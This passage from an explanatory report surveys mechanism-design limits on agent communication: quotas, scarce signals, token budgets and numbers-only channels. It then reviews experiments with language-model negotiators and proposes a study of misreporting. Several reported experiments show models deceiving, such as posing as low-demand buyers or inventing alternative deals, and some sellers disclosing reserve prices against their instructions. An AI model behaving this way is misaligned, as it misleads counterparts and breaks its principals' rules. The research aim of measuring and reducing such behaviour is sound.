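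Jackson and Sonnenschein also proved that an agent that is as truthful as the quota allows gets close to its intended average gain, whatever the others do. In the example, B has to say "urgent" 50 times. If B can't tell which of A's days are urgent, A loses the same on average whichever days B picks. So in every equilibrium, the agents' average gains approach the intended ones as K grows. The midpoint auction between a buyer and a seller lacks this guarantee because it also has an equilibrium without any trade.

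Linking can even overcome Myerson and Satterthwaite's limit on trade between a buyer and a seller. In Jackson and Sonnenschein's example, each side has five possible values and must report each one in exactly a fifth of the trades. A buyer that understates its value in one trade must then overstate it in another. As the number of trades grows, the share decided correctly approaches 100%.

However, a seller who happens to have high costs in nearly all of the trades might lose by taking part. Jackson and Sonnenschein therefore let each agent withdraw after seeing the results, but only from all the trades at once. *A note on linked bargaining* describes a version with slightly richer messages in which the loss shrinks exponentially as trades are added.

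Quotas can replace payments in general if the series of decisions is long enough. In *Quota Mechanisms*, Ball and Kattwinkel (2023) proved that quotas can approximate a decision rule as closely as we like if and only if payments could make honest reporting optimal under that rule in a single decision.

### How many misreports a quota forces

If a quota requires an agent to report exactly 50 of 100 days as urgent, an agent with 54 urgent days has to call four of them routine, and one with 46 has to call four routine days urgent. In general, if X of n days are urgent and the quota is n/2, the agent has to misreport |X − n/2| days.

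For four days, there are 16 equally likely patterns. Six of them have exactly two urgent days and force no misreports. Eight have one or three urgent days and force one misreport, and two have none or four and force two. The average is (8 × 1 + 2 × 2)/16 = 0.75. For any even n, it is

(n/2) × C(n, n/2)/2^n,

where C(n, n/2) is the number of ways to choose half of the days. For 100 days, this gives 50 × 0.0796 = 3.98.

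For large n, the formula is close to 0.4 × √n. Days with and without urgent jobs partly cancel out, so the typical distance from an even split grows only with the square root of the number of days. Four times as many days means twice as many misreports in total, or half as many per day.

| Days linked | Forced misreports per agent | Share of reports | Efficiency loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| No quota | – | 50% | 23% |
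| 4 | 0.75 | 19% | 8.7% |
| 16 | 1.57 | 9.8% | 4.5% |
| 100 | 3.98 | 4.0% | 1.8% |
| 10,000 | 39.9 | 0.4% | 0.2% |

The quota causes some misreports that a fully honest agent would not otherwise make, but it prevents many more. Even a four-day quota cuts the efficiency loss by more than half.

Ball and Kattwinkel proved that, with one agent and two types, the expected share of wrong decisions is at most 1/(2√K), or 5% when K = 100. The bound holds for any frequency of urgent days, as long as the operator knows that frequency.

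### More than two kinds of claim

Jackson and Sonnenschein originally stated that agents would lie as rarely as the quota permits. Ball, Jackson and Kattwinkel (2022), in *Comment on Jackson and Sonnenschein (2007)*, found that this is not always true when there are three or more types.

Suppose an agent has three jobs, and each runs best on a machine of its own size. A quota requires the agent to report one job as small, one as medium and one as large, but it has two large jobs and a medium one. It could meet the quota with one lie by calling a large job small, but that job would then crash on the small machine. The agent prefers to tell two lies, calling a large job medium and the medium job small, because both jobs then run slowly but finish.

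Ball and colleagues showed that chains like this are limited in length. With m types, an agent lies at most m − 1 times as often as the quota requires. The share of lies still falls to zero as the number of decisions grows, so Jackson and Sonnenschein's theorem holds with this looser definition of "approximately truthful". With only two types, such as "urgent" and "routine", the agent lies no more often than the quota requires, so the original definition still holds.

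Quotas take much longer to work when the vocabulary is larger. In Ball and Kattwinkel's general bound, the expected share of wrong decisions for one agent is at most (m − 1)^1.5/(2√K), where m is the number of types and K is the number of decisions. Keeping that bound to 5% takes 100 decisions with two types but 72,900 with ten, which is about 200 years of daily decisions. A small vocabulary helps quotas work, although it does little for honesty in a single round of free talk.

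### Scarce signals in job markets

Job applicants can tell every employer that it is their first choice, so employers have little reason to believe them. *Preference Signaling in Matching Markets* (Coles, Kushnir and Niederle, 2010) studies what happens when each applicant can send this signal to only one employer.

In the smallest example, two firms and two workers rank each other at random, and each firm can make one offer. A match is worth 1 with a first choice and x with a second choice, where x is between 0 and 1. Without signals, each firm makes an offer to its favourite worker. Half the time both firms choose the same worker, so there are 1.5 matches on average.

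If each worker can send one signal, the worker sends it to their favourite firm. A firm that hears only from its second choice can then make that worker an offer, knowing that the worker will accept. If firms do this, the average number of matches rises to 1.75, and a worker's expected payoff rises from (2 + x)/4 to (6 + x)/8. (The paper gives 3/4 instead of (6 + x)/8, which leaves out the cases where a worker ends up with its second choice.) A firm's expected payoff changes from 3/4 to (5 + 2x)/8, which is higher only if x is above 1/2. Firms may lose because each safe offer can take the other firm's first choice.

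A limit on signals doesn't force anyone to lie, because every worker has exactly one favourite firm. The processor's operator could likewise let each agent mark one day a week as its most important. The operator wouldn't need to know how often jobs are urgent, but it wouldn't learn whether the marked day was urgent.

When workers have similar preferences, some may do better by signalling to a less popular firm than to their favourite. Coles and colleagues found that signals still increase the number of matches for one class of similar preferences. But *Matching Markets with Signals* (Kushnir, 2009) found that if preferences are very similar, signals reduce the number of matches and the firms' gains.

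Some evidence suggests that people respond to scarce signals. Since 2006, the American Economic Association has let job-seeking graduate students signal interest to up to two employers. Coles and colleagues cite suggestive evidence that these signals raise the chance of an interview. They also cite a field experiment on a Korean dating website, where users were more likely to accept a date if the request came with one of a limited number of "virtual roses".

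### Artificial currencies

A quota lets an agent report that a day is urgent, but a budget of tokens also lets it report how urgent. *Online Resource Sharing* (2025) analyses a mechanism in which each agent starts with tokens in proportion to its fair share of the resource and bids them in a first-price auction every round. The tokens have no other use. If A and B each get 50 tokens for 100 days, every token A spends on a routine day leaves it one fewer for urgent days. In a related mechanism from *Dynamic Allocation of Public Goods with Approximate Core Equilibria* (2025), the operator counts all of an agent's reports as zero once its budget is nearly gone.

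Agents shade token bids as well, but they do so to save tokens for days when they need the hour more.

*Robust Equilibria in Shared Resource Allocation via Strengthening Border's Theorem* (2025) points out that, without money, we can't meaningfully compare what the resource is worth to different agents. Research on these currencies therefore often compares what each agent gets with its "ideal utility", the most it could get on average from its fair share of the rounds. If A could choose any 50 of the 100 days, it would choose its urgent ones and get 40 credits a day on average, compared with 25 from a random half. A and B can't both reach 40, because they sometimes have urgent jobs on the same day. If urgent jobs always came first, each would average 32.5, or 81% of its ideal.

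*Online Resource Sharing* looks for bidding strategies that guarantee an agent a certain share of its ideal utility, whatever the other agents do. If every agent has such a strategy, each gets at least that share in any equilibrium.

Fixed budgets suit a fixed number of rounds. When sharing continues indefinitely, some systems keep the total number of tokens constant by redistributing the tokens that winners spend. *To Spend or to Gain* (2024) studies bidding with such tokens, known as karma. *Robust Pseudo-Markets for Reusable Public Resources* (2023) extends token auctions to agents that need a resource for several rounds in a row.

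### Exaggerated votes in a mediated negotiation

A cap on strong claims doesn't always work. In *Protocols for Negotiating Complex Contracts*, Klein, Faratin and colleagues (2003) simulated two agents negotiating a contract with 100 optional clauses, where the value of each clause depended on which others were included. A mediator started from a random contract and proposed about 2,500 changes, one at a time. Each agent voted on each change with a strong accept, weak accept, weak reject or strong reject, so each vote took two bits.

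The mediator scored a strong acceptance as 1, a weak acceptance as 0, a weak rejection as −1 and a strong rejection as −2. It adopted a change if the two agents' scores added up to zero or more, so one agent's strong acceptance could override the other's weak rejection. The mediator also adopted some changes with negative totals, especially early on, so that the negotiation wouldn't get stuck at a mediocre contract.

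When both agents voted truthfully, the contracts reached 99% of the maximum possible total value. But an agent could gain by making all its votes strong, because it would win more overrides and block more of the other agent's overrides.

Klein and colleagues first considered limiting the number of strong votes. A low limit wasted the information in the votes. A high limit let an exaggerating agent save its strong votes for the end of the negotiation and then shift the contract in its favour. Giving both agents the same total number of overrides didn't work either.

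Capping the gap between the agents' overrides did work. Neither agent could be more than three overrides ahead of the other at any point in the negotiation. The table gives each agent's result as a share of the best contract for that agent.

| Votes | Without the override cap | With the override cap |
|---|---|---|
| Both truthful | 84% each | 84% each |
| One exaggerates | 93% for the exaggerator, 66% for the other | 78% for the exaggerator, 81% for the other |
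| Both exaggerate | 81% each | 79% each |

Without the cap, each agent did better by exaggerating, whatever the other did, although both did worse when both exaggerated than when both were truthful. The cap made truthful voting better in either case, because an exaggerating agent used up its overrides on changes that hardly mattered to it, while a truthful one used them where it had more to gain. When both agents were truthful, the cap lowered the total value from 99% to 98%.

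A cap on strong votes may have failed here because the decisions depended on one another. Jackson and Sonnenschein assume that a claim is worth the same wherever it falls in the series, but in this negotiation a late vote could be worth more than an early one. The evidence for the override cap comes only from simulations with certain exaggeration strategies. Klein and colleagues did not prove that truthful voting is always best, and listed a proof as a goal for later work.

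### If the operator expects the wrong frequency

Suppose A's jobs are urgent on 60% of days but its quota is 50%. A then has to misreport on about ten days in every 100, and applying the quota over more days doesn't reduce that share. Drug regulators face the same difficulty when they look for doctors who prescribe opioids unusually often, since some doctors have more patients who need them.

Ball and Kattwinkel proved that, when there are two types, the share of wrong decisions over a long series is at most the error in the quota. An error of one percentage point therefore leads to at most one wrong decision in 100. No other way of linking an agent's decisions gives a better guarantee.

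More flexible rules encourage exaggeration. If A could say "urgent" on 40 to 60 days, it would say it on 60, regardless of how many jobs were urgent. If the operator first spent a few weeks counting A's claims to set the quota, A would exaggerate during those weeks to get a larger one. Ball and Kattwinkel showed that no linking mechanism can approach the same decision rule for every frequency within a range, unless the rule always gives the agent what it wants. This is because an agent whose jobs are urgent 50% of the time can always behave like one whose jobs are urgent 51% of the time.

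Payments avoid this problem. If A were the only agent and the hour cost 50 credits, A would buy it only on urgent days, however many there were.

A quota can work even if the operator doesn't know how biased an agent is. *Managing Persuasion Robustly* (Bergemann, Gan and Li, 2026) gives the example of a chief executive who has to cut staff but doesn't know how large a division its manager would like. If the executive dismisses 10% of the division whatever the manager's evaluations show, the manager can't affect its size. The manager then does best to design evaluations that identify the right people to dismiss.

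Bergemann and colleagues proved that quotas minimise the worst-case loss when the decision-maker knows neither the adviser's bias nor what information the adviser can provide. In their model, the adviser shares the decision-maker's goals apart from this bias and can commit to a way of reporting. The quota therefore encourages useful evaluations and isn't needed to prevent lying.

### Related needs, short stays and extra accounts

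The square-root rate assumes that an agent's needs are independent from day to day. If urgency instead comes in ten-day stretches, 100 days contain only ten independent draws, and the expected number of forced misreports rises from 4 to about 12. Some mechanisms test whether an agent's whole sequence of reports is plausible, but Ball and Kattwinkel note that these require precise knowledge of how the agent's needs change over time.

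Agents' needs may also be correlated. Suppose both agents' jobs are urgent on the same days, and the operator gives the hour to B whenever they make the same claim. If B is honest, A can't get the hour on urgent days, because B also says "urgent". A does better by saying "routine" on those days and "urgent" on all the others, when it gets the hour for a job worth 20 credits. All of A's reports are then false, but A still meets its quota exactly.

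Timing also matters because agents usually learn their needs day by day. If an agent reports honestly until it has used up its quota for one of the two claims, the expected number of misreports is the same as before, but they all come at the end. With a false claim, A gains 10 credits now and loses 40 later, so A benefits if it values later credits at less than a quarter of today's. Jackson and Sonnenschein's result for decisions made over time therefore requires patient agents as well as a long series.

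An agent that leaves after 50 days can say "urgent" every day without exceeding a quota of 50 in 100 days. Shorter quota periods would prevent this but force more misreports, up to 19% of reports when the period is four days.

Quotas also depend on each agent having only one identity. If A had two accounts, each allowed to say "urgent" on 50 of 100 days, it could say "urgent" every day by splitting the days between them. For groups of three or more, Jackson and Sonnenschein's mechanism guards against collusion by replacing an agent's reports with random ones if they are too closely related to another agent's. This check could catch two accounts that took turns. But if each account chose its 50 days at random, A would still say "urgent" from at least one account on about 75 of the 100 days.

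None of these results comes from language-model agents. The theorems concern agents that plan optimally, and Klein and colleagues' simulated agents followed fixed voting rules. To ration its claims, a language-model agent would have to count them over many sessions and weigh today's need against future needs. It couldn't do this if it started each day with no memory of earlier days.

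## Experiments that replace free text with numbers

Researchers have also tried a simpler limit on language-model agents, letting them exchange numbers but no text. Their experiments give a fair idea of what agents lose under this limit. They reveal much less about misreporting, because the limit stops agents from making any claims, true or false, and the researchers rarely looked for other forms of misreporting.

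### Supply contracts with the text removed

The closest direct test comes from *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (Liang and Xu, 2026). A buyer and a seller bargained over the order quantity and the total payment. Each unit cost the seller $30 to make, and the buyer could resell it for $60. Only the buyer knew whether demand was high (80 units on average) or low (40 units), and the seller considered both equally likely. The agents took turns making offers for up to ten rounds, and each offer came with a short free-text message.

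Each of nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba bargained 240 times against a copy of itself. Liang and Xu then repeated all 2,160 negotiations without text messages, so the agents could only propose a quantity and a payment, or accept or reject a proposal. In the table, efficiency is the share of the maximum possible surplus that the agents achieved, ignoring delay. Each cell gives the result with text first, then the result with numbers only.

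| Model tier | Agreement | Efficiency | Rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagship | 100% / 100% | 98.9% / 98.3% | 3.25 / 3.23 |
| Mid-tier | 99.9% / 98.8% | 96.4% / 92.5% | 2.93 / 3.39 |
| Baseline | 96.8% / 90.6% | 91.0% / 87.7% | 2.75 / 2.81 |
| All | 98.9% / 96.4% | 95.4% / 92.8% | 2.98 / 3.15 |

Removing the text raised the average efficiency loss from 4.6% to 7.2%. Most of the increase came from negotiations that ended without a deal, which count as zero efficiency. The deals the agents reached were roughly 96% efficient in both formats. Baseline models failed to agree more often, while mid-tier models mostly still agreed but on worse quantities.

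The loss of efficiency also depended on patience. Liang and Xu told the agents how quickly a deal lost value to each side with each round. Removing the text lowered efficiency by 0.5 percentage points when both sides kept 90% of the value from one round to the next, and by 4.8 points when the buyer kept 40% and the seller 90%. These figures leave out a smaller loss from the extra rounds. For an agent that keeps 90% per round, 0.17 more rounds reduce the value of a deal by about 2%.

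### Who gained from the change

The averages hide large differences between models.

| Model | Buyer's share with text | Buyer's share with numbers | Efficiency with text | Efficiency with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 39.8% | 64.1% | 84.6% | 74.7% |
| GPT-5-mini | 41.9% | 51.3% | 94.0% | 92.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 37.9% | 40.5% | 98.2% | 97.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 44.3% | 41.7% | 98.7% | 97.1% |
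| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.4% | 45.9% | 99.1% | 98.9% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 53.9% | 50.2% | 99.8% | 100.0% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 52.7% | 50.0% | 89.8% | 91.4% |
| Qwen3-32B | 66.8% | 60.2% | 96.1% | 85.7% |
| Qwen3-Max | 91.4% | 91.0% | 98.7% | 97.9% |

GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-32B account for almost nine tenths of the total fall in efficiency. The other seven models lost 0.4 points on average, so for most of them the text contributed little to the size of the surplus.

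Removing free text had more effect on how some models divided the gains between buyers and sellers. Without text, the two smaller OpenAI models gave buyers a larger share, while Gemini 3 Flash and Gemini 3 Pro gave them a smaller one. The other five models showed no statistically detectable shift. A firm that removes free text may therefore shift money from buyers to sellers or the reverse, depending on the model.

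Liang and Xu state that the three providers rank the same by buyer's share with or without text. Their figures for individual models don't quite support this. With text, buyers received 40% on average with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. With numbers only, the averages are 52%, 46% and 67%, so OpenAI and Google change places. GPT-4o-mini causes this reversal, and without it both providers average 46%. Its shares are also hard to interpret because in more than a third of its deals with text, one side accepted a contract that lost it money, which can push the buyer's share below zero or above 100%.

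### Posing as a smaller buyer

To study deception, Liang and Xu had another model, Claude Haiku 4.5, label what each buyer's message disclosed about demand. On average, 48% of a high-demand buyer's messages disclosed its type truthfully, 48% withheld it and 4.0% posed as a low-demand buyer. Low-demand buyers posed as high-demand buyers in 1.4% of their messages. The label comes close to measuring false claims, because the experimenters had assigned each buyer's type. But it covers only claims about demand, and Liang and Xu report no such label for the numbers-only negotiations.

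For a second set of labels, the judge compared the messages of both sides with their private reasoning. It found appeals to fairness alongside purely selfish reasoning in 56.5% of turns, hidden profits in 14.1%, invented constraints in 9.4% and false final offers in 0.7%. Only some of these are false statements. An agent that calls its offer fair while thinking about its own profit may be insincere, but "fair" has no agreed meaning that would make the claim false. Liang and Xu call these labels exploratory and did not validate them against human judgements.

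Removing the messages eliminates everything these labels count, but a buyer with high demand can still hide its type by ordering like one with low demand. The buyer's private information is a single bit, and one offer can carry about 19 bits if quantities go up to 100 units and payments up to $4,800 in whole dollars.

Suppose such a buyer orders 40 units instead of 80. It would sell practically all of them for $2,400, which leaves $1,200 after production costs. With 80 units, the surplus would be $2,161, since demand sometimes falls short of the order. If the seller believes that demand is low, it expects a surplus of only $961 from the 40 units. Suppose that it always claims a fixed share of the surplus it expects:

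- If it claims half, an honest buyer keeps $1,080 and a posing one keeps $720.
- If it claims 87%, an honest buyer keeps $281 and a posing one keeps $364.

On these assumptions, a buyer earns more by posing only if the seller takes more than 80%. Bargaining theory predicts a seller's share of 87% when the buyer is much less patient than the seller. With text, however, sellers played by the models took only about 60% in that case. At that share, the buyer would keep $864 by being honest and $624 by posing. This may be one reason, unrelated to the format, why so few buyers lied about demand.

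Another result in the paper suggests that removing the text didn't reduce posing. If high-demand buyers had stopped ordering too little, their deals should have become more efficient, but efficiency was about 96% in both formats after correcting for failed negotiations. This evidence is indirect, and comparing the quantities ordered in each format would be a better test.

### A house sale in words and in numbers

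*LLM Rationalis?* (Shah, Agarwal and colleagues, 2025) compared the same two formats in the sale of a house. The asking price was $240,000. The seller's private minimum was $225,000, and the buyer's private maximum was $235,000. Each of four smaller OpenAI models bargained against a copy of itself in 100 simulated negotiations. The figures for people come from an earlier experiment with the same house.

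| | Median price with text | Median price with numbers | Turns with text | Turns with numbers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 5.0 | 4.8 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $225,000 | $225,000 | 5.3 | 4.9 |
| o4-mini | $226,300 | $226,000 | 5.8 | 5.2 |
| GPT-4.1-nano | $228,500 | $228,000 | 6.2 | 5.6 |
| People | $230,000 | $230,000 | 5.6 | 5.1 |

The format hardly affected prices in the house sale. In both formats, people split the gains evenly and the models favoured the buyer. Negotiations over the house became slightly shorter without text, whereas those over supply contracts became slightly longer. The house sale had only one number to settle, and neither side had to work out what kind of partner it faced, which may explain the difference.

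Some agents lied when they could write free text. The o4-mini agents invented an alternative deal in 7% of cases, GPT-4.1-nano in 5% and people in 3%. In further tests, models invented alternatives more often when their prompts left out the details of the house and its neighbourhood. The numeric format made such inventions impossible, yet the median price changed by at most $500. The lies may still have helped the agents who told them, since a change in 7% of negotiations would barely affect a median.

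When agents could write text, sellers running on GPT-4.1-nano, GPT-4.1-mini and o4-mini often revealed their lowest acceptable price early, although their instructions forbade it. When agents could send only numbers, GPT-4.1-mini and GPT-4o-mini sellers also revealed theirs early, since a seller can reveal its minimum by offering it. Banning text therefore does not stop sellers from exaggerating or from revealing their minimum.

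### Ten numbers can carry 100 bits

A numbers-only rule may also leave agents with far more capacity than they need. In *When Numbers Start Talking* (2026), Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues had pairs of agents send each other exactly ten numbers of up to three digits before choosing between two actions. Each number can take 1,000 values, from 0 to 999, so the number of possible messages is

1,000^10 = 10^30, or 10 × log2(1,000) ≈ 99.7 bits.

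Ten three-digit decimal numbers can carry about 100 bits, roughly as much as seven or eight words from a vocabulary of 10,000. In another version, the agents used hexadecimal numbers, which have 16 digits instead of ten. Three hexadecimal digits allow 4,096 values, or 12 bits, so ten numbers can carry 120 bits. An agent needs only one bit to announce its next action and ten bits to announce a complete plan for a ten-round game.

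The agents played four games that differ in how much the players' interests conflict. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, each agent does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither defects than if both do. In Harmony, cooperating is always best. Stag Hunt and Snowdrift lie in between. The experimenters also gave each agent a cooperative or a selfish personality.

The experiment compared eight conditions. In one, agents sent no messages, and in another, they wrote in English. The other six used numbers, in either decimal or hexadecimal. Agents sent numbers with an instruction to communicate, generated numbers without being told to communicate, or had random numbers inserted by the software. In total, the agents played 26,880 games.

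Numbers that another agent wrote measurably affected what the receiver did. Random numbers from the software had no such effect in single games, and in repeated games any link with the receiver's actions was no stronger than chance. The receivers were therefore responding to something in the agents' messages, not just to the presence of digits.

When told to communicate, all four models (GPT-4o, Mistral Large, Claude Haiku 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3) used a small set of numbers, many taken from the game's payoffs. For example, an agent might repeat the payoff for mutual cooperation to suggest that both cooperate. The set usually became smaller with repetition. Both agents in each pair ran on the same model, so the receiver may also have recognised habits it shared with the sender.

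The effects of messages on play differed between models. Messages changed payoffs for most models and games, but not in a predictable direction. They tended to reduce cooperation when at least one agent had a selfish personality, although the size and direction of this effect also depended on the model. Buscemi and colleagues trust the GPT-4o results most because it played consistently without messages. The other three models either almost always chose the same action or varied a great deal, which makes any effect of messages harder to detect.

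None of these experiments measures misreporting. The experimenters assigned no meaning to the numbers, so the agents had no agreed meaning to violate. If the agents developed their own code, an observer would have to decode it before judging whether they used it honestly.

### What models lose without a sentence

Some models play worse when they can't write anything. *Communication Enhances LLMs' Stability in Strategic Thinking* (Lorè and Heydari, 2026) tested four small open models, with 7 to 9 billion parameters, in a ten-round Prisoner's Dilemma. In one condition, each agent sent a one-sentence message before every choice. The prompts warned agents that messages were not binding and to treat them with caution.

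For each model and each of six framings (such as business or international relations), the experimenters averaged the agents' cooperation rates in each round and measured how far those averages deviated from a smooth curve. Messages reduced the deviation in most combinations of model and framing. With Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 in the business framing, the typical deviation fell from 0.41 to 0.005, on a scale where 1 is the maximum. Falcon 3 improved much less, and not at all in the social and team framings.

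The average cooperation rate can stay steady even when every agent keeps switching, for example if half of the agents cooperate in odd rounds and the other half in even rounds. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (Lorè, Zhu and Heydari, 2026) therefore counts how often each agent changed its action from one round to the next. The study used the same four models and the same four kinds of game as Buscemi and colleagues, with 100 pairs of agents for each combination of model, game, framing and condition.

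Without messages, agents switched actions 63.8% of the time. With one sentence per round, they switched 18.9% of the time. The effect varied greatly between models:

| Model | Fall in switching, percentage points |
|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 83.2 |
| Granite 3.3 8B | 73.5 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 14.5 |
| Falcon 3 7B | 8.3 |

Of the 96 combinations of model, game and framing, 71 became significantly steadier and five, all with social or team framings, became less steady.

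The agents also earned 0.4 to 1.0 more points per round with messages, depending on the game, on a payoff scale of 0 to 5. In Harmony, an agent gains nothing by switching away from the cooperative action, so much of the switching there was poor play. The messages seem to have helped the models settle on a sensible action. An operator that bans text to prevent lies could lose this benefit, at least with small models.

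Messages helped larger models too when they had to coordinate. In *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), Yao, Zou and Hawkins had two agents each buy resources from a common pool for private projects. If their combined orders exceeded the supply of any resource, neither earned anything in that round. The agents ran on Claude 4.5 Sonnet, GPT-5 mini or Qwen 3.5 Flash and could send up to five messages each before ordering.

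When the agents' goals conflicted most, they earned 63.2% of the best joint reward with messages and 18.0% without. Their orders exceeded the supply in about 30% of rounds with messages and 78% without. When both agents could get their own best result at once, messages still raised efficiency from 56.8% to 87.2%, because the agents had to choose compatible plans.

These experiments compare text with silence, so they don't show what agents would lose by switching from text to numbers. A very small channel may preserve part of the benefit. Yao and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Madmoun in which one-word messages raised cooperation in Stag Hunt from 0% to 48.3%. They also cite MT-PingEval, a benchmark that limits total tokens (the pieces of words that models process) and varies the number of turns. In that benchmark, models often failed to make use of extra turns, even though they shared a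 goal.

### Sending probabilities instead of choices

If agents may send only numbers, the choice of numbers affects how much information they can share. In *Narrowing the Collaboration Gap, Probably*, Shi, Hussing and colleagues (2026) studied two agents that see different parts of a maze and want to find the same correct move. Each agent either names the move it considers best or gives a probability for every possible move. With four possible moves and probabilities in whole percentages, naming a move conveys 2 bits, while giving the probabilities conveys about 17.

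A simpler problem from the paper shows what a bare choice can leave out. Alice and Bob have to choose between actions 0 and 1. Each holds clues that affect the probability that action 1 is correct:

1. Alice's first clue raises the probability from 50% to 70%, so she favours action 1.
2. Bob's clue moves it to 85% or 55%, depending on what he sees. Either way, he still favours action 1.
3. If he says only "action 1", Alice can't tell which of the two he means. If he says "55%", she can combine this with her second clue, which may lower the probability to 45%. Action 0 is then the better choice.

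When the agents share only their choices, they never use any clue beyond Alice's first, and they choose the wrong action in a quarter of all cases. If they share exact probabilities instead, they always end up choosing the action that all their clues together support.

The advantage of reporting probabilities is less reliable with language models. When they wrote down their probabilities, they often did no better than when they gave only their choices. Shi and colleagues then corrected the probabilities by comparing earlier reports with the correct answers. If an agent is right only 70% of the time when it reports 90%, for example, the correction replaces 90% with 70%. With the corrected probabilities, performance improved for every model tested.

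This correction works against honest errors, but an agent that gains by exaggerating could respond by exaggerating more, like the agent in the processor example whose operator learned to subtract 4.8 minutes. The maze agents shared a goal, so they had no reason to exaggerate. The experiment compares two restricted formats, so it also doesn't show that either is better than free text.

### When people write their own promises

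Experiments with people suggest that a fixed list of messages can make lying more common. In *The Aversion to Lying* (2009), by Lundquist, Ellingsen and colleagues, sellers negotiated with buyers, and only the sellers knew how skilled they were. Some sellers could write freely, some could send only a prepared statement or promise, and some couldn't communicate at all. Free-form messages led to the fewest lies and the most efficient outcomes. Sellers were also more reluctant to lie when the lie was larger or the promise was stronger.

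In *Bare Promises* (2010), Charness and Dufwenberg gave players a ready-made promise to cooperate, which they could choose to send. The promise increased trust and cooperation much less than free-form messages had in their earlier work. In *How Communication Improves Efficiency in Bargaining Games* (2002), Valley, Thompson and colleagues let some buyers and sellers communicate before they submitted sealed offers. These pairs realised more of the gains from trade than pairs who couldn't communicate, partly because many of them agreed on a price that both then submitted.

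People may take a ready-made promise less seriously because it is so easy to send. If the only options are "I promise to cooperate" and a blank message, a player who intends to defect will also choose the promise. The receiver then has little reason to rely on it, and a sender who knows this may feel less guilty about breaking it. A promise in the sender's own words takes more effort and can refer to the situation, so it may be easier to believe and harder to break.

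People don't always lie less when they can write more freely. In the experiment by Serra-Garcia and colleagues, a larger vocabulary reduced lying, but people made vague statements instead, and the outcomes stayed the same. In the house sale, where neither side had to rely on a promise, the median price was the same whether or not people could use words.

It is unclear whether any of this carries over to language models. A model's earlier messages usually remain in the text it works from, so a promise in its own words could influence its later choices without anything like guilt. Agents that exchange a sentence each round play more steadily, which fits this idea. To test it, an experimenter could have some agents write a promise and others pick the same promise from a list, then compare how often each group keeps it.

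### The experiment that is missing

None of these studies varies the length, vocabulary or number of messages while measuring misreporting the same way under each limit. Liang and Xu label deception and Shah and colleagues count invented alternatives, but both do so only in negotiations with text. The other experiments on language models measure payoffs, steadiness or coordination. A study filling this gap could reuse the processor hour.

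Two agents would each receive a private value between 0 and 100 credits and send messages to an operator, also a language model, which would give the hour to one of them. The winner would earn its value and pay nothing, so both would have reason to exaggerate. The experimenter would change one limit at a time:

- Vocabulary: a choice of 2, 4, 16 or 101 statements about the agent's value, or free text.
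- Length: free text of at most 5, 20 or 100 words.
- Rounds: one message from a list of 64, two from a list of 8, or six yes-or-no answers. All three allow 6 bits, so any difference would come from the rounds.

The messages on the lists would have to be claims, such as "my value is between 50 and 75", because offers cannot be true or false. The agents should also have the same room for private reasoning in every condition, because writing a message may itself help a model think.

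Simply counting false statements would still favour small vocabularies. Suppose an agent always adds 10 credits to its value, and each message on the list stands for an equal part of the range. The agent makes a false statement only when the extra 10 credits push it into a higher part:

| Messages on the list | False statements |
|---|---|
| 2 | 10% |
| 4 | 30% |
| 10 | 90% |
| 101 | Over 99% |

The agent exaggerates by the same amount in every row. A better measure is the error in the operator's estimate of each agent's value. The operator would make this estimate privately after reading the messages, and the experimenter would record how many credits it was above or below the true value. This also works when an agent sends a vague message or none at all.

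In a control condition, a simple program would replace the two agents and always send the most accurate message the communication limit allows. Any value lost there must come from the limit or from the operator's mistakes. The further loss with real agents would measure the harm from misreporting.

For example, the best attainable average is 66.7 credits when values are evenly spread. If honest programs can say only whether their value is above 50, the average is 62.5. Suppose that language models reached 55 credits under this limit and 53 with free text, and that honest free text reached 66. The limit would then cut the loss from misreporting from 13 credits to 7.5 and add 3.5 credits of other losses, for a net gain of 2. (The figures for language models and for honest free text are invented.)

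In a second control, the two agents would share the value of the hour, whoever got it. They would gain nothing by exaggerating, so any remaining false claims would probably be errors.

The experiment would have to be fairly large. Detecting a fall in the misreporting rate from 30% to 20% would take about 290 independent trials per condition, at the usual 5% significance level and 80% power. Detecting a fall from 30% to 25% would take about 1,250. Liang and Xu ran 240 negotiations per model in each format, and 9,840 in their whole study. Running 300 trials per condition for each of four models would take 13,200 trials across the 11 conditions, before the controls. Some trials should pair different models, because two copies of one model may interpret each other's vague or coded messages more accurately than agents from two firms would.

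## Building the limits into agent protocols

An operator can tell agents in their prompts to send only offers or numbers, but language models sometimes break such rules. Software can enforce the limit by checking every message before delivering it. This works well for blocking messages in the wrong format, but false reports that follow the format can still get through.

### From agent languages to Agent2Agent

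The idea of building limits into agent protocols is older than language models. *Beyond Message Passing* (Yuan, Lyu et al., 2026) surveys 18 agent protocols and traces their history to languages such as FIPA-ACL, in which each message carried a label for its purpose, such as a query or a commitment. These languages had precise meanings, but their hand-built vocabularies were too rigid for open-ended tasks.

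Another early protocol, the contract net, fixed the order of messages. One agent announces a task, others reply with offers, and the first agent accepts or rejects them. *LLM-X* (Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan, 2026) rebuilt this exchange with a gateway that checks each message against a template. In two-minute tests with 5 to 12 agents and the loosest rule for accepting offers, messages took 1 to 7 milliseconds on average, so such checks need not slow agents down. However, the agents were simple scripts, so the tests provide no evidence about language models.

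The Agent2Agent protocol (A2A), which Google announced in April 2025, lets agents from different firms find each other and hand over tasks. It specifies how messages travel and which stages a task goes through, but not the content of a negotiation. In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) propose adding bargaining and auction rules on top of A2A.

### A typed exchange and its checks

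In one scheme, a program sits between the agents and delivers only messages that fit a template and follow the rules. It returns any other message to the sender with an error. An agent can make an offer, accept one, or reject one and leave. An offer gives the task, the turn number, the sender's share of each resource and the deadline.

Suppose A and B divide the processor hour this way and have to finish by turn 4:

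1. A sends an offer for turn 1 that gives it a share of 0.8. Every field is valid, so the program delivers it.
2. B replies with an offer that gives it a share of 1.2. No share can exceed 1, so the program returns the offer and A never sees it.
3. B tries again with a share of 0.5, and the program delivers the offer as turn 2.
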